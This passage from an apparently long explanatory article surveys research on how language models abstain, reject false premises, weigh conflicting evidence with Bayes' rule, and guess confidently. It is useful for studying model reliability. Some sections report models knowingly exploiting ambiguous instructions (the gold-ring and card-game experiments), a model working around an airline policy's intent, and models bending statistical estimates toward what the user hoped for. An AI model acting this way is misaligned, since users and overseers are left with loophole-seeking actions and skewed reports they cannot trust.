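Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically reliable for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Abstention depended far more on the model than on whether a right answer was available. OpenAI's models are at both ends of the table, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of how often it abstains.

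Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false. That seems harsh, because a model that doesn't know what a particular Arctic paper found has good reason to abstain even when the right answer is on the list. Astra seems to have abstained for this reason. It answered only 37% of the questions when the right option was present, but got about nine in ten of those right. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on nearly half and got about 59% of the rest right. That was no better than the Gemini models, which answered almost everything, so a model can abstain often without abstaining on the right questions.

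Even Astra chose a wrong answer 25.9% of the time when the right one was removed from the list. It had probably answered most of these questions correctly when the right answer was listed, so it may well have detected that the finding was missing and chosen another option anyway. Language models wrote and checked all the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the options marked wrong may be defensible.

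### When the evidence itself is missing

Deleting evidence is closer to the duty officer's problem than deleting an option. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of this kind, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and answerable ones for comparison. Some questions have no known answer, some depend on personal opinion, some rest on a false premise, and some ask about events after the model's training. The rest are underspecified because the user's intention is unclear or the context lacks a detail. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" cannot be answered without the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question from ordinary problems.

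The study covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Llama 3.1 family, all older than the models in the Arctic test. Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on a set of questions with no known answer to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They abstained more on mathematics problems with deleted context, but less on questions about recent events.

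A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention and matched human labels 88% of the time. It also counted caveats and partial answers as abstentions, so a narrow definition of abstention doesn't explain the low scores.

Newer models do much better on at least one of these datasets. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used 10,000 examples from SQuAD 2.0, in which a model answers questions about a passage that sometimes lacks the answer. Frontier models wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 28.9% to 51.1% for open-weight models without extra training for the task. SQuAD 2.0 has been public since 2018, so its questions may have been in the models' training data. The task is also an easy form of the problem, because the model only has to detect that a fact is missing from a passage.

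Underspecified questions are harder for models, as a 2026 competition showed. Models had to continue a conversation using supplied documents. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), one team's account of its entry, gives scores by type of question. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.78 out of 1 on answerable questions, 0.79 on unanswerable ones and 0.34 on underspecified ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.77 on answerable questions and 0.32 on underspecified ones. The gap is large, though there were only 78 underspecified questions. According to the team, the competition's designers found that models committed to one plausible reading even when the prompt told them to ask for more information.

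The officer should therefore expect a single model to behave unevenly. If someone asks for the aircraft's altitude and the log doesn't give it, a good model will probably point that out. If someone asks what the observer's "Falcon" was doing, the same model may assume that "Falcon" means the fighter and describe its movements, because it has found material that fits that reading.

### More reasoning, fewer abstentions

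In AbstentionBench, training models to reason made them less likely to abstain when a question lacked necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, respectively). Abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on and where accuracy improved. When the models failed to abstain, they often invented the deleted context and then solved the resulting problem.

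Longer reasoning didn't fix this. When the team let s1.1 use more tokens before answering, accuracy rose, but abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the team varied its reasoning effort. In Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, abstention dropped after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that such rewards favour guessing over a safe fallback.

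*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* supports the finding with a second comparison, between ordinary and reasoning versions of six families of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, an advantage that came from four of the six families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt had told them that information might be missing and to stop if it was.

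The same researchers gave a small set of these questions to people and analysed the answers of 83 participants. People recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they had seen examples of both kinds and chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to raise the problem in their own words.

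Reasoning doesn't force a model to guess. All eight models in the Arctic test ran at high reasoning effort, and their abstention rates when the right answer was present ranged from 0% to 63%. Wilcox and colleagues didn't run the same models without reasoning, so we can't tell from their data whether Astra abstained because of its reasoning or in spite of it. Still, the 2025 result came from open models with a particular kind of training, and it may not apply to the systems of 2026.

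### Questions with a false premise

Some questions contain a false premise rather than leaving out information. If the officer asks "What did the pilot say in reply to the second call?" and the log records no reply, the model should correct the premise instead of making up a reply.

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests an extreme form of this. Steel.dev describes the March 2026 version as 100 nonsense prompts on software, finance, law, medicine and physics, built with 13 techniques such as citing a plausible framework that doesn't exist. A reply can clearly reject the premise, question it but carry on, or accept it. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time. Arena later ranked 88 model configurations, whose rates of clear rejection ranged from 2%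 to 91%. Claude models took the top eleven places, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* recorded 34 clear rejections and 39 partial challenges for the chat version of GPT-5.5, which leaves 27 prompts it accepted.

All 100 prompts are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%, and a score of 91% doesn't show that a model can tell nonsense from sensible questions. The test also needs sensible questions that contain unfamiliar terms.

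Anthropic's own test gives less extreme figures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the test results the company published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that the model replied honestly to false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures can't be compared with those in earlier reports because Anthropic had made the test harder.

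Models can also reject a premise that is true. *DeclineCraft* (2026) asked models about material newer than their training data. Without access to documents, models denied the premise in 32.4% of their replies to questions they had no way to answer. In 9 of 14 model families, models denied the premise more often than they plainly admitted not knowing. When a search system supplied documents in a single step, denials fell to 13.8%.

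These denials were unsupported conclusions, because the material did exist. They look like caution, so a careless scorer might count them as abstentions. If an officer asked about an aircraft type that entered service last month, a model could firmly state that no such type exists. That would do more harm than "I have no information on it", because it might lead the officer to discard a correct sighting.

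### Noticing an ambiguity and answering anyway

A model that gives one definite answer to an ambiguous question may have missed the second meaning, or it may have detected the ambiguity and answered anyway. The first problem calls for more knowledge or better comprehension, and the second for a change in how the model responds to ambiguity it detects.

Tests like BullshitBench can't separate failing to notice a problem from noticing it and answering anyway. The critique *BullshitBench v2* points out that the benchmark's charts are labelled "detection rate", although the scoring is based on what the reply does. A model that notes that a term isn't standard but then builds an answer around it has detected something, but can still be scored as failing.

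Models' written reasoning suggests that they often notice when information is missing. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning, followed by definite answers. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, the models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often don't explicitly abstain when it can't.

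*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models a reason to look for a second reading of a request. In one experiment, the model had a stock of objects, such as gold rings, with instructions to keep as many as possible but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. When asked separately whether a user who says "some" wants one or more than one, it chose "more than one" every time, so it could identify the ordinary meaning and still act on the unusual one.

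The second experiment rules out a simpler explanation, that a model has a fixed way of reading such phrases. Choi and colleagues wrote rules for a card game in the form "A and B or C", which can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". On the chosen cards, the two readings gave different scores. Each rule appeared twice with the scores swapped, so a model that always read it the same way would have no net gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest net gain, which means that it changed its reading depending on which one scored higher. In one published example, it wrote out both readings and then argued for the one worth 90 points. It was still far from choosing the higher-scoring reading every time. On cards where only one outcome was possible, the larger models followed the rules more than nine times in ten, so they weren't simply claiming the higher score.

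The result varied by model and task. Qwen models and reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1 usually gave away more than one object. A tax version of the second experiment is difficult to interpret because many models predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less tax, which removes the intended conflict. Choi and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect how it reached its answer. The same caution applies to the written doubts in AbstentionBench.

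In a later case, a model exploited an ambiguity without being told to. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test in which the model had to apply an airline's policy. The policy barred direct changes to a booking, and the model found a permitted way around it for the customer. The model stopped doing this when the testers spelled out that the policy was meant to prevent any route to a change.

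These experiments show that some models can find a second reading when they have a use for one, but not that they look for one every time. The officer's model has no such use, because a request to summarise the observer's note doesn't reward it for mentioning business jets. It may never have generated that reading, or it may have considered it and left it out, and the officer can't tell which from the summary alone. Asking the model what else "Falcon" could mean might help the officer find out, if the model knows that Dassault makes business jets by that name.

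## How models weigh noisy and contradictory evidence

Even a large amount of evidence can fail to settle a question, because some of it is unreliable and some contradicts the rest. The usual standard for deciding how much each item should count is Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate of an explanation with how well the evidence separates it from the alternatives. The rule gives a number that we can compare with a model's answer.

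### One alert in ten thousand

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 alerts from a company's security software comes from a real intrusion, and the rest have harmless causes. One indicator, such as a login from an unfamiliar country, appears in 99% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones (these figures are invented). If the indicator appears, how likely is an intrusion?

When the indicator fires, the chance of an intrusion is just under 1%, although 99% may seem like the obvious answer. Out of a million alerts, 100 are real, and the indicator fires for 99 of them. It also fires for 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless alerts. An intrusion therefore caused 99 of the 10,098 alerts where the indicator fires.

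Bayes' rule reaches the same answer by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. Here it is 99% / 1%, or 99. The odds of an intrusion were 1 to 9,999 and are now 99 to 9,999, which is 1 to 101. The indicator has made an intrusion almost a hundred times as likely as before, but the probability is still only about 1%.

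A second indicator with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 99 again, but only if it is independent of the first. This means that if we already knew whether the alert was real, learning that one indicator had fired wouldn't change our estimate of whether the other had. Two independent indicators raise the probability to about 50%. If the second one copies the first, because two products read the same log or two reports quote the same informant, it fires whenever the first does, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at about 1%.

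Many real pairs of indicators are partly dependent. In the table, the partly dependent indicator fires in 99% of real cases but also in half of the harmless cases where the first indicator has already fired.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the alert | 1 | 0.01% |
| One indicator | 99 | 0.98% |
| Two indicators that copy one source | 99 | 0.98% |
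| Two partly dependent indicators | 196 | 1.92% |
| Two independent indicators | 9,801 | 49.5% |
| Three independent indicators | 970,299 | 99.0% |

A model that reads "two sources confirm the intrusion" has to work out which row applies. If the reports don't show this, the model should ask where each source got its information.

### When a warning is right

The decision to warn also depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. A warning does harm only if the threat is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Silence does harm only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is p × M. Warning is the cheaper choice when

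p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for a warning is a probability of 1/51, or about 1.96%. One indicator, at 0.98%, falls below the threshold, while two independent ones easily exceed it. The partly dependent pair reaches 1.92%, just short of the threshold, so the decision would reverse if the two were slightly less dependent.

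At the threshold, it would be right to issue warnings even though 50 out of 51 would be false alarms. A prudent warning is therefore different from a claim that the threat is real. At a probability of 2%, a model could reasonably write "Isolate this server until someone has checked it, although the cause is probably harmless." The sentence "An intruder has broken into this server" would be an unsupported conclusion at 2%, and even at 49.5%.

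Security and radar logs don't show how much harm a false alarm or a missed threat would do. When a model recommends a warning without that information, the recommendation rests on assumptions about both harms, and the person who receives it should be able to see those assumptions.

### Radio silence before Pearl Harbor

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. On 26 November, American stations picked up the last radio signals that analysts attributed to the Japanese aircraft carriers. The Office of Naval Intelligence took the silence that followed to mean that the carriers were in their home ports.

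Blum and Paté-Cornell's mathematical model divides the Pacific into triangular regions and advances in half-day steps. At each step, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the carriers are in each region, given how likely silence would be there. It then moves the probabilities forward according to how far the ships could sail toward each possible target. The probability of silence is 0.8 in home waters and the open ocean, 0.5 near the possible targets, and 0.2 near the coast of China and the Japanese-held Mandate Islands.

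On those figures, silence was equally likely whether the carriers were crossing the open Pacific or in port. The likelihood ratio was 1, so the Navy read too much into the silence. It was evidence about the target, however, because a fleet bound for Manila Bay would soon have been near the Philippines, where silence was less likely. Each quiet day therefore made an attack there a little less likely and an attack on Oahu a little more likely.

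The calculation also allows for faulty sources. The Navy had two listening stations, and Blum and Paté-Cornell gave them a 70% and a 90% chance of working. There was therefore a 3% chance that both had failed, in which case silence would not have been evidence of anything. Blum and Paté-Cornell also treat sources that depend on each other as one source, to avoid counting the same report twice.

In the model, Oahu never became the likely target. Its starting probability was 9.5%, compared with 85.5% for Manila Bay. Even on 6 December, the day before the attack, the probability of an attack on Oahu within a week was 2.5%. Yet the model recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability was too small to show on the researchers' chart.

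The costs explain this. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an unannounced strike on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert at 0.00001. They count the cost of the alert whether it proves true or false, so the threshold is that cost divided by the loss the alert averts. Leaving aside timing, that is 1 in 100,000, but their model also assigns a higher cost to early alerts and assumes that the fleet needed two days' notice to respond.

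This example illustrates a method but doesn't prove that it would have saved the fleet. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders weighed these costs, so they chose the values themselves, and the date of the alert depends strongly on those values. They also warn that a calculation like theirs can't detect errors in its own starting probabilities. An analyst who starts out convinced that Manila is the target will still be convinced after applying Bayes' rule correctly to each new piece of evidence.

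### Base rates and belief updating in language models

Some language models neglect base rates, which is the mistake about the indicator. *CogBias* (2026) cites Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), who found that GPT-4, now several generations old, neglected them about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that both people and models do better when a problem gives counts instead of percentages, as the example of the million alerts does.

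Later models did well on an easier problem. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) a puzzle that psychologists had already given to people. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of them had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second estimate should have been, given the model's first estimate and these shares. Across 420 sessions per model, both models came close to the calculated figure, as people had.

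However, in at least 99% of trials the models said that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, the person performing surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The models therefore showed that they could recognise decisive evidence, but the puzzle hardly tested whether they could weigh a base rate against an indicator that sometimes gives false positives.

The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude first estimated the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery, it gave a probability of 100% in all 210 sessions. When it estimated those shares last, its median answer was 95%, which is inconsistent with its later statement that nurses never perform surgery. GPT-4o showed a similar effect, and people showed a smaller one. Asking a model how often the evidence appears in harmless cases before asking for its verdict could make its estimate more coherent.

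Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to judge a hypothetical person who had reasoned about gender and professions in this way. The models condemned the person for the kind of inference they had just made, and did so more strongly than people had. So if a model criticizes an analyst for using base rates about a group of people, that is weak evidence that the analyst misused those rates.

*BASIL* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model updates coherently, separately from whether it is accurate. The tester asks the model for a probability before and after showing it some evidence, then compares the second probability with what Bayes' rule implies from the first. A model can pass with a badly wrong starting probability, as the analyst fixed on Manila would.

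Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured coherence using token probabilities instead of asking models for percentages. They tested five families of open models that had not been trained to act as assistants. In one item, the speaker prefers reading "social observers", and the researchers measured how far this shifted the model's odds between William Shakespeare and Jane Austen as the favourite author. They also measured the probability the model assigned to the phrase "social observers" after each author's name. The ratio of those two probabilities gives the shift that Bayes' rule requires.

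Larger models followed the rule more closely. Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the shifts the rule required and the shifts the model made was 0.66 for a Llama 3 model with 1.2 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. The best model in the paper's table, Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters, shifted in the right direction 75.8% of the time.

Every model also shifted its odds too little. Qwen's average shift was 0.48 of the required one on a logarithmic scale, so an indicator that should multiply the odds by 99 would multiply them by only about 9. Imran and colleagues don't know the cause, but suspect it has to do with how improbable their evidence phrases were as text. They caution that the results may not extend to larger models or models with assistant training.

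Besides under-reacting to evidence, models can update in the wrong direction. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models acted as decision-makers in a trial and estimated the probability of a conviction over three rounds of evidence. Stronger evidence had more effect, as it should. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, their estimates fell sharply, even when the prompt told them to use Bayes' rule. Weak evidence of guilt should raise the probability slightly or barely change it. The models seem to have treated it as a sign that the whole case was weak, perhaps by averaging the evidence instead of adding it up.

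The same study found higher conviction rates when the evidence came in an order that formed a coherent story. If this applies to a radar log, a silent transponder, a change of course and a missed radio call could look more threatening in a sequence that suggests a plan than in a list. The order can be informative if it is the order of events, but not if it is only the order in which somebody pasted the reports into the prompt.

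### Documents that disagree

People often connect a language model to a search system that retrieves documents and adds them to the prompt. The documents may contradict each other or what the model learned in training. Bayes' rule treats conflicting evidence like any other evidence, with one likelihood ratio for each document.

The civil aviation office matched the radar track to a cargo flight, but the observer insisted that it was a fighter. If one fighter uses this route for every 20 cargo flights, the odds of a fighter start at 1 to 20. The observer says "fighter" for 80% of fighters and 10% of cargo aircraft, so this report multiplies the odds by 8. The office reports a match for 95% of cargo flights and 5% of fighters, so its report divides the odds by 19. The odds of a fighter are then 1/20 × 8 / 19, or a probability of about 2%.

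A contradiction between two sources therefore doesn't mean that both are equally likely to be right, but the better source isn't always far more likely to be right either. If the observer mistook only one cargo aircraft in a thousand for a fighter, the same calculation would put the probability of a fighter at 68%. The result depends on error rates that are in neither report, so a model that picks one side should state its assumptions about the sources.

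There is evidence that models can hold on to a conclusion too firmly and that they can give one up too easily. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) cites Wilie and colleagues (2024), who found that most models failed to revise their initial conclusions after receiving contradictory information. It also cites Agarwal and Khanna (2025), who found that confident, wordy arguments could persuade models to accept falsehoods. In *DeclineCraft*, models sometimes denied a true premise about recent events even when a search system supplied documents, seemingly because their learned knowledge overrode the documents. These results don't establish which failure is more common in current models, but they suggest that a model's final answer can depend on how a document is written as well as on what it reports.

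A document that has no bearing on the question has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the probability, however long or authoritative it is. If every document in the file is irrelevant, the model has only the base rate and should reply that the file does not answer the question. Frontier models do this fairly well when a short passage lacks a fact, as in the *SAGE-QA* test. They have more trouble when a long text contains the relevant fact among many irrelevant ones, as an experiment with advertisements shows.

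### Sources with something to gain

A statement is weak evidence if the source would have made it whether or not it was true. If a salesman praises 95% of good products and 90% of bad ones, his praise has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Intelligence reports can have the same problem, because informants may want money, and a government that reports a neighbour's aircraft may want support against that neighbour.

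Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, ran three experiments to test whether models allow for a speaker's motives. The first was a game in which two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. The first player had easier images with the same answers. The second player made a guess, saw either the first player's advice or that player's secretly observed answer, and could then revise the guess. In the second player's role, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved less toward advice than toward the observed answer, as people do. They also relied more on the first player when both could win than when they were competing.

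When the models wrote out their reasoning, they revised their guesses further toward the other player's number. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the distance, while people moved about a third. Wu and colleagues see this as a possible sign of too much trust. But the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, and the other player had the easier task, so large revisions may have been sensible.

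For their next experiment, they wrote short scenarios about finance, property and medicine in which someone recommends an option. The recommender was one of four people who differed in how close they were to the listener, and had one of four incentives to make the recommendation. To work out how much a rational listener should believe, the researchers assumed that a speaker chooses words by weighing two rewards:

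joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's goodwill, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely generous one. A recommendation from a selfish speaker with a large commission should change the listener's opinion very little. The researchers asked each model, in separate questions, how trustworthy each speaker was and how attractive each incentive was. They used the answers to calculate how much the recommendation should count, then compared that with the model's rating of the option.

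The best models did this well. The correlation between actual and rational ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning models scored lower, at 0.71 for o1, 0.72 for o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. R1 scored 0.79 when it received the recommendation directly, but −0.14 when it advised a user who had received it. The researchers limited the reasoning models to 750 tokens of output, which is short for models that normally reason at length, and sampled them fewer times than most of the other models.

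The models did much worse on real advertisements. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the product and brand names, and asked three of the models how good each product was, how trustworthy the channel was and how much it gained from the deal. The correlation with the rational ratings fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised most of the correlations, with the highest reaching 0.31.

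Length seems to be part of the problem. In one condition with that added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero on the longest. In another, it was 0.30 on the shortest quarter and 0.08 on the longest. Wu and colleagues report that the rational calculation fitted the short transcripts better in all twelve comparisons, though both correlations were effectively zero in two of them. Long advertisements may differ from short ones in other ways, so the extra text may not have caused the drop.

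The experiment is also limited because it tests whether a model's rating of a product fits the model's own view of the seller, and nobody checked whether the products were any good. A model might have had a fair reason to depart from the calculation, such as technical details in the advertisement. Still, correlations near zero mean that the ratings hardly reflected the models' own judgments of who was speaking and why. A ten-page report is more like the advertisements than the short scenarios, so an officer who pastes one into a prompt can't count on the model to discount a source with something to gain unless instructed to.

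### Confidence under opposition

A rational forecaster can't expect to become more confident in a claim, because someone who knows they will be 80% sure tomorrow already has a reason to be 80% sure today. New evidence may move the probability up or down, but the expected change has to be zero. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which language models violated it on simple artificial data.

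Prasad and Nguyen found that language models became more overconfident as a debate went on. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, argued assigned sides of six policy questions in 60 debates. After each speech, the model privately estimated its probability of winning. Only one side can win, so these estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

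To test whether each model was confident simply because it thought it was the better debater, Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their opponent was equally capable. Confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%, a smaller increase.

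The timing of the bets may account for some of the rise. When a model bet after its closing speech, it had its own final arguments but not its opponent's. It had information that the opponent was writing a closing speech too, so it should have allowed for that, but the rise is not purely a reaction to counter-arguments. Prasad and Nguyen also had no reliable way to decide who had won. AI judges disagreed with each other, and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. The overconfidence result doesn't depend on the judges, because the average has to be 50% whoever wins, but we can't tell from these data which individual bets were reasonable.

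College debaters are overconfident too. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

The result may not fully apply to analysts, since debaters try to win rather than find out what is true. It is most relevant when a model has committed to an identification and the user disputes it. If the officer objects that the aircraft might be civil, and the model replies with a longer defence and a higher percentage, the new percentage may reflect the model's latest arguments more than any new evidence. Prompting the debaters to consider why their opponent might win cut the rise in confidence to 3.1 points (from 67.0% to 70.1%).

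### What the requester hopes to find

People who ask for an analysis usually have some idea of the answer they want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested whether such hopes change how a model reads the same data. Allen and Peterson generated 60 months of prices for 50 invented hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. They set the mergers to raise prices by about 7% to 10% in three departments and to have no effect in the other three. The average rise at the end of the period was 4.17%. Because the increases were gradual, a sound but simpler analysis of the whole period would find about 2%.

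Fourteen models received the data and tools to run statistical code. In the neutral version of the request, the user wanted to "determine" whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two, the user wanted to "show" that they do in one version and that they do not in the other. Most models ran each version 30 times. The experiment produced 2,160 responses, including those for a copy of the data relabelled as shops and revenue.

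The best models generally moved their estimates toward the answer the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the most accurate on the neutral question, reported much smaller effects when the user hoped for none. To compare models, Allen and Peterson calculated how much of the estimate disappeared:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate when the user wants no effect) / neutral estimate

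A model whose estimate fell from 2% to 0.5% would score 0.75, and one that ignored the user's wish would score zero. Models that were more accurate on the neutral question tended to have higher compliance, as did newer models. The pattern also held for the shop data.

Allen and Peterson suggest that more capable models bend their analyses more towards what the user wants because they know more defensible ways to analyse the data and are better at picking up the user's wishes. A weaker model may know only one method and apply it regardless. Allen and Peterson also considered whether capable models would be better at ignoring irrelevant cues, but their data count against this. The trend rests on only 14 models and one kind of statistical problem, and the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

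Allen and Peterson argue that when a user says "I want to show", a helpful model could present the findings sympathetically but should not change the estimate. This answers the possible objection that the phrase is an instruction, and that a model which builds the requested case is only doing its job. Their argument is persuasive when the result is passed on to other people. Unlike the user who asked for the case against a price rise, a colleague who later sees only "no significant effect" has no way to know that the question produced it.

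Human analysts also show this kind of instability. Allen and Peterson cite a study in which 29 teams of researchers answered the same question with the same data. Their estimates ranged from a slight negative effect to almost a threefold increase in the odds, and neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the differences.

They recommend asking a question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms and comparing the answers. The officer could ask the model what the aircraft is, then, in separate conversations, ask it to show that the aircraft is hostile and that it is harmless. If the identification changes with the request, the officer shouldn't rely on any of the three answers. If it stays the same, the wording probably didn't produce it, although the model could still be making the same mistake three times.

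## Why models answer with confidence, and what makes them more cautious

A user's wording can pull a model toward an answer, but models also guess when the user hasn't hinted at one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first phase of training leads a model to make some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. They add that later phases could teach it not to guess, but developers judge their models mostly by tests that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and added a trial with four commercial models.

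### False statements from true text

In the first phase, developers adjust a model until the text it produces resembles its training text. This works well for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns that recur millions of times, but badly for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

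To show why such errors are likely, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements in this imaginary task are true ones from the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. A statement counts as "sorted valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. The model's error rate when writing then has a lower limit:

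error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often such statements appear in its training text.

If the model never saw a person's birthday and has no other clue to it, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The cut-off is 1/364, so every date falls below it and is rejected, including the right one. Only the right date is sorted wrongly, but it makes up half of the sorting task, so the sorting error rate is 1/2. V/E is 1/364, and δ is zero because no date is above the cut-off. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks all dates equally often is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

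Training tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would bring it closer to its training text, and training makes that kind of adjustment. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, and they conclude that a model that never errs must be poorly calibrated. This kind of calibration differs from the match between confidence and accuracy. A model that writes "I don't know" where its training text would have named a date departs from that text, but its stated confidence can still be accurate.

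When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model that has completed only the first phase of training should hallucinate at least about as often as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier proved a narrower version of the result, which covered neither prompts nor replies such as "I don't know".

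No training text contains the identity of one silent aircraft on one morning, so the duty officer's question resembles the birthday question. But the aircraft's identity does follow some patterns, since most aircraft on a route may be civil, and the log and flight plans add evidence. The theorem therefore explains why a model would name an aircraft it can't identify, but not how often the name would be wrong.

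### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. A request for clarification usually earns nothing either.

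Ranking models by accuracy can place the less reliable model higher. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

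p − (1 − p) × L

Now set L to t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence we want the model to have before it answers. Answering beats abstaining when

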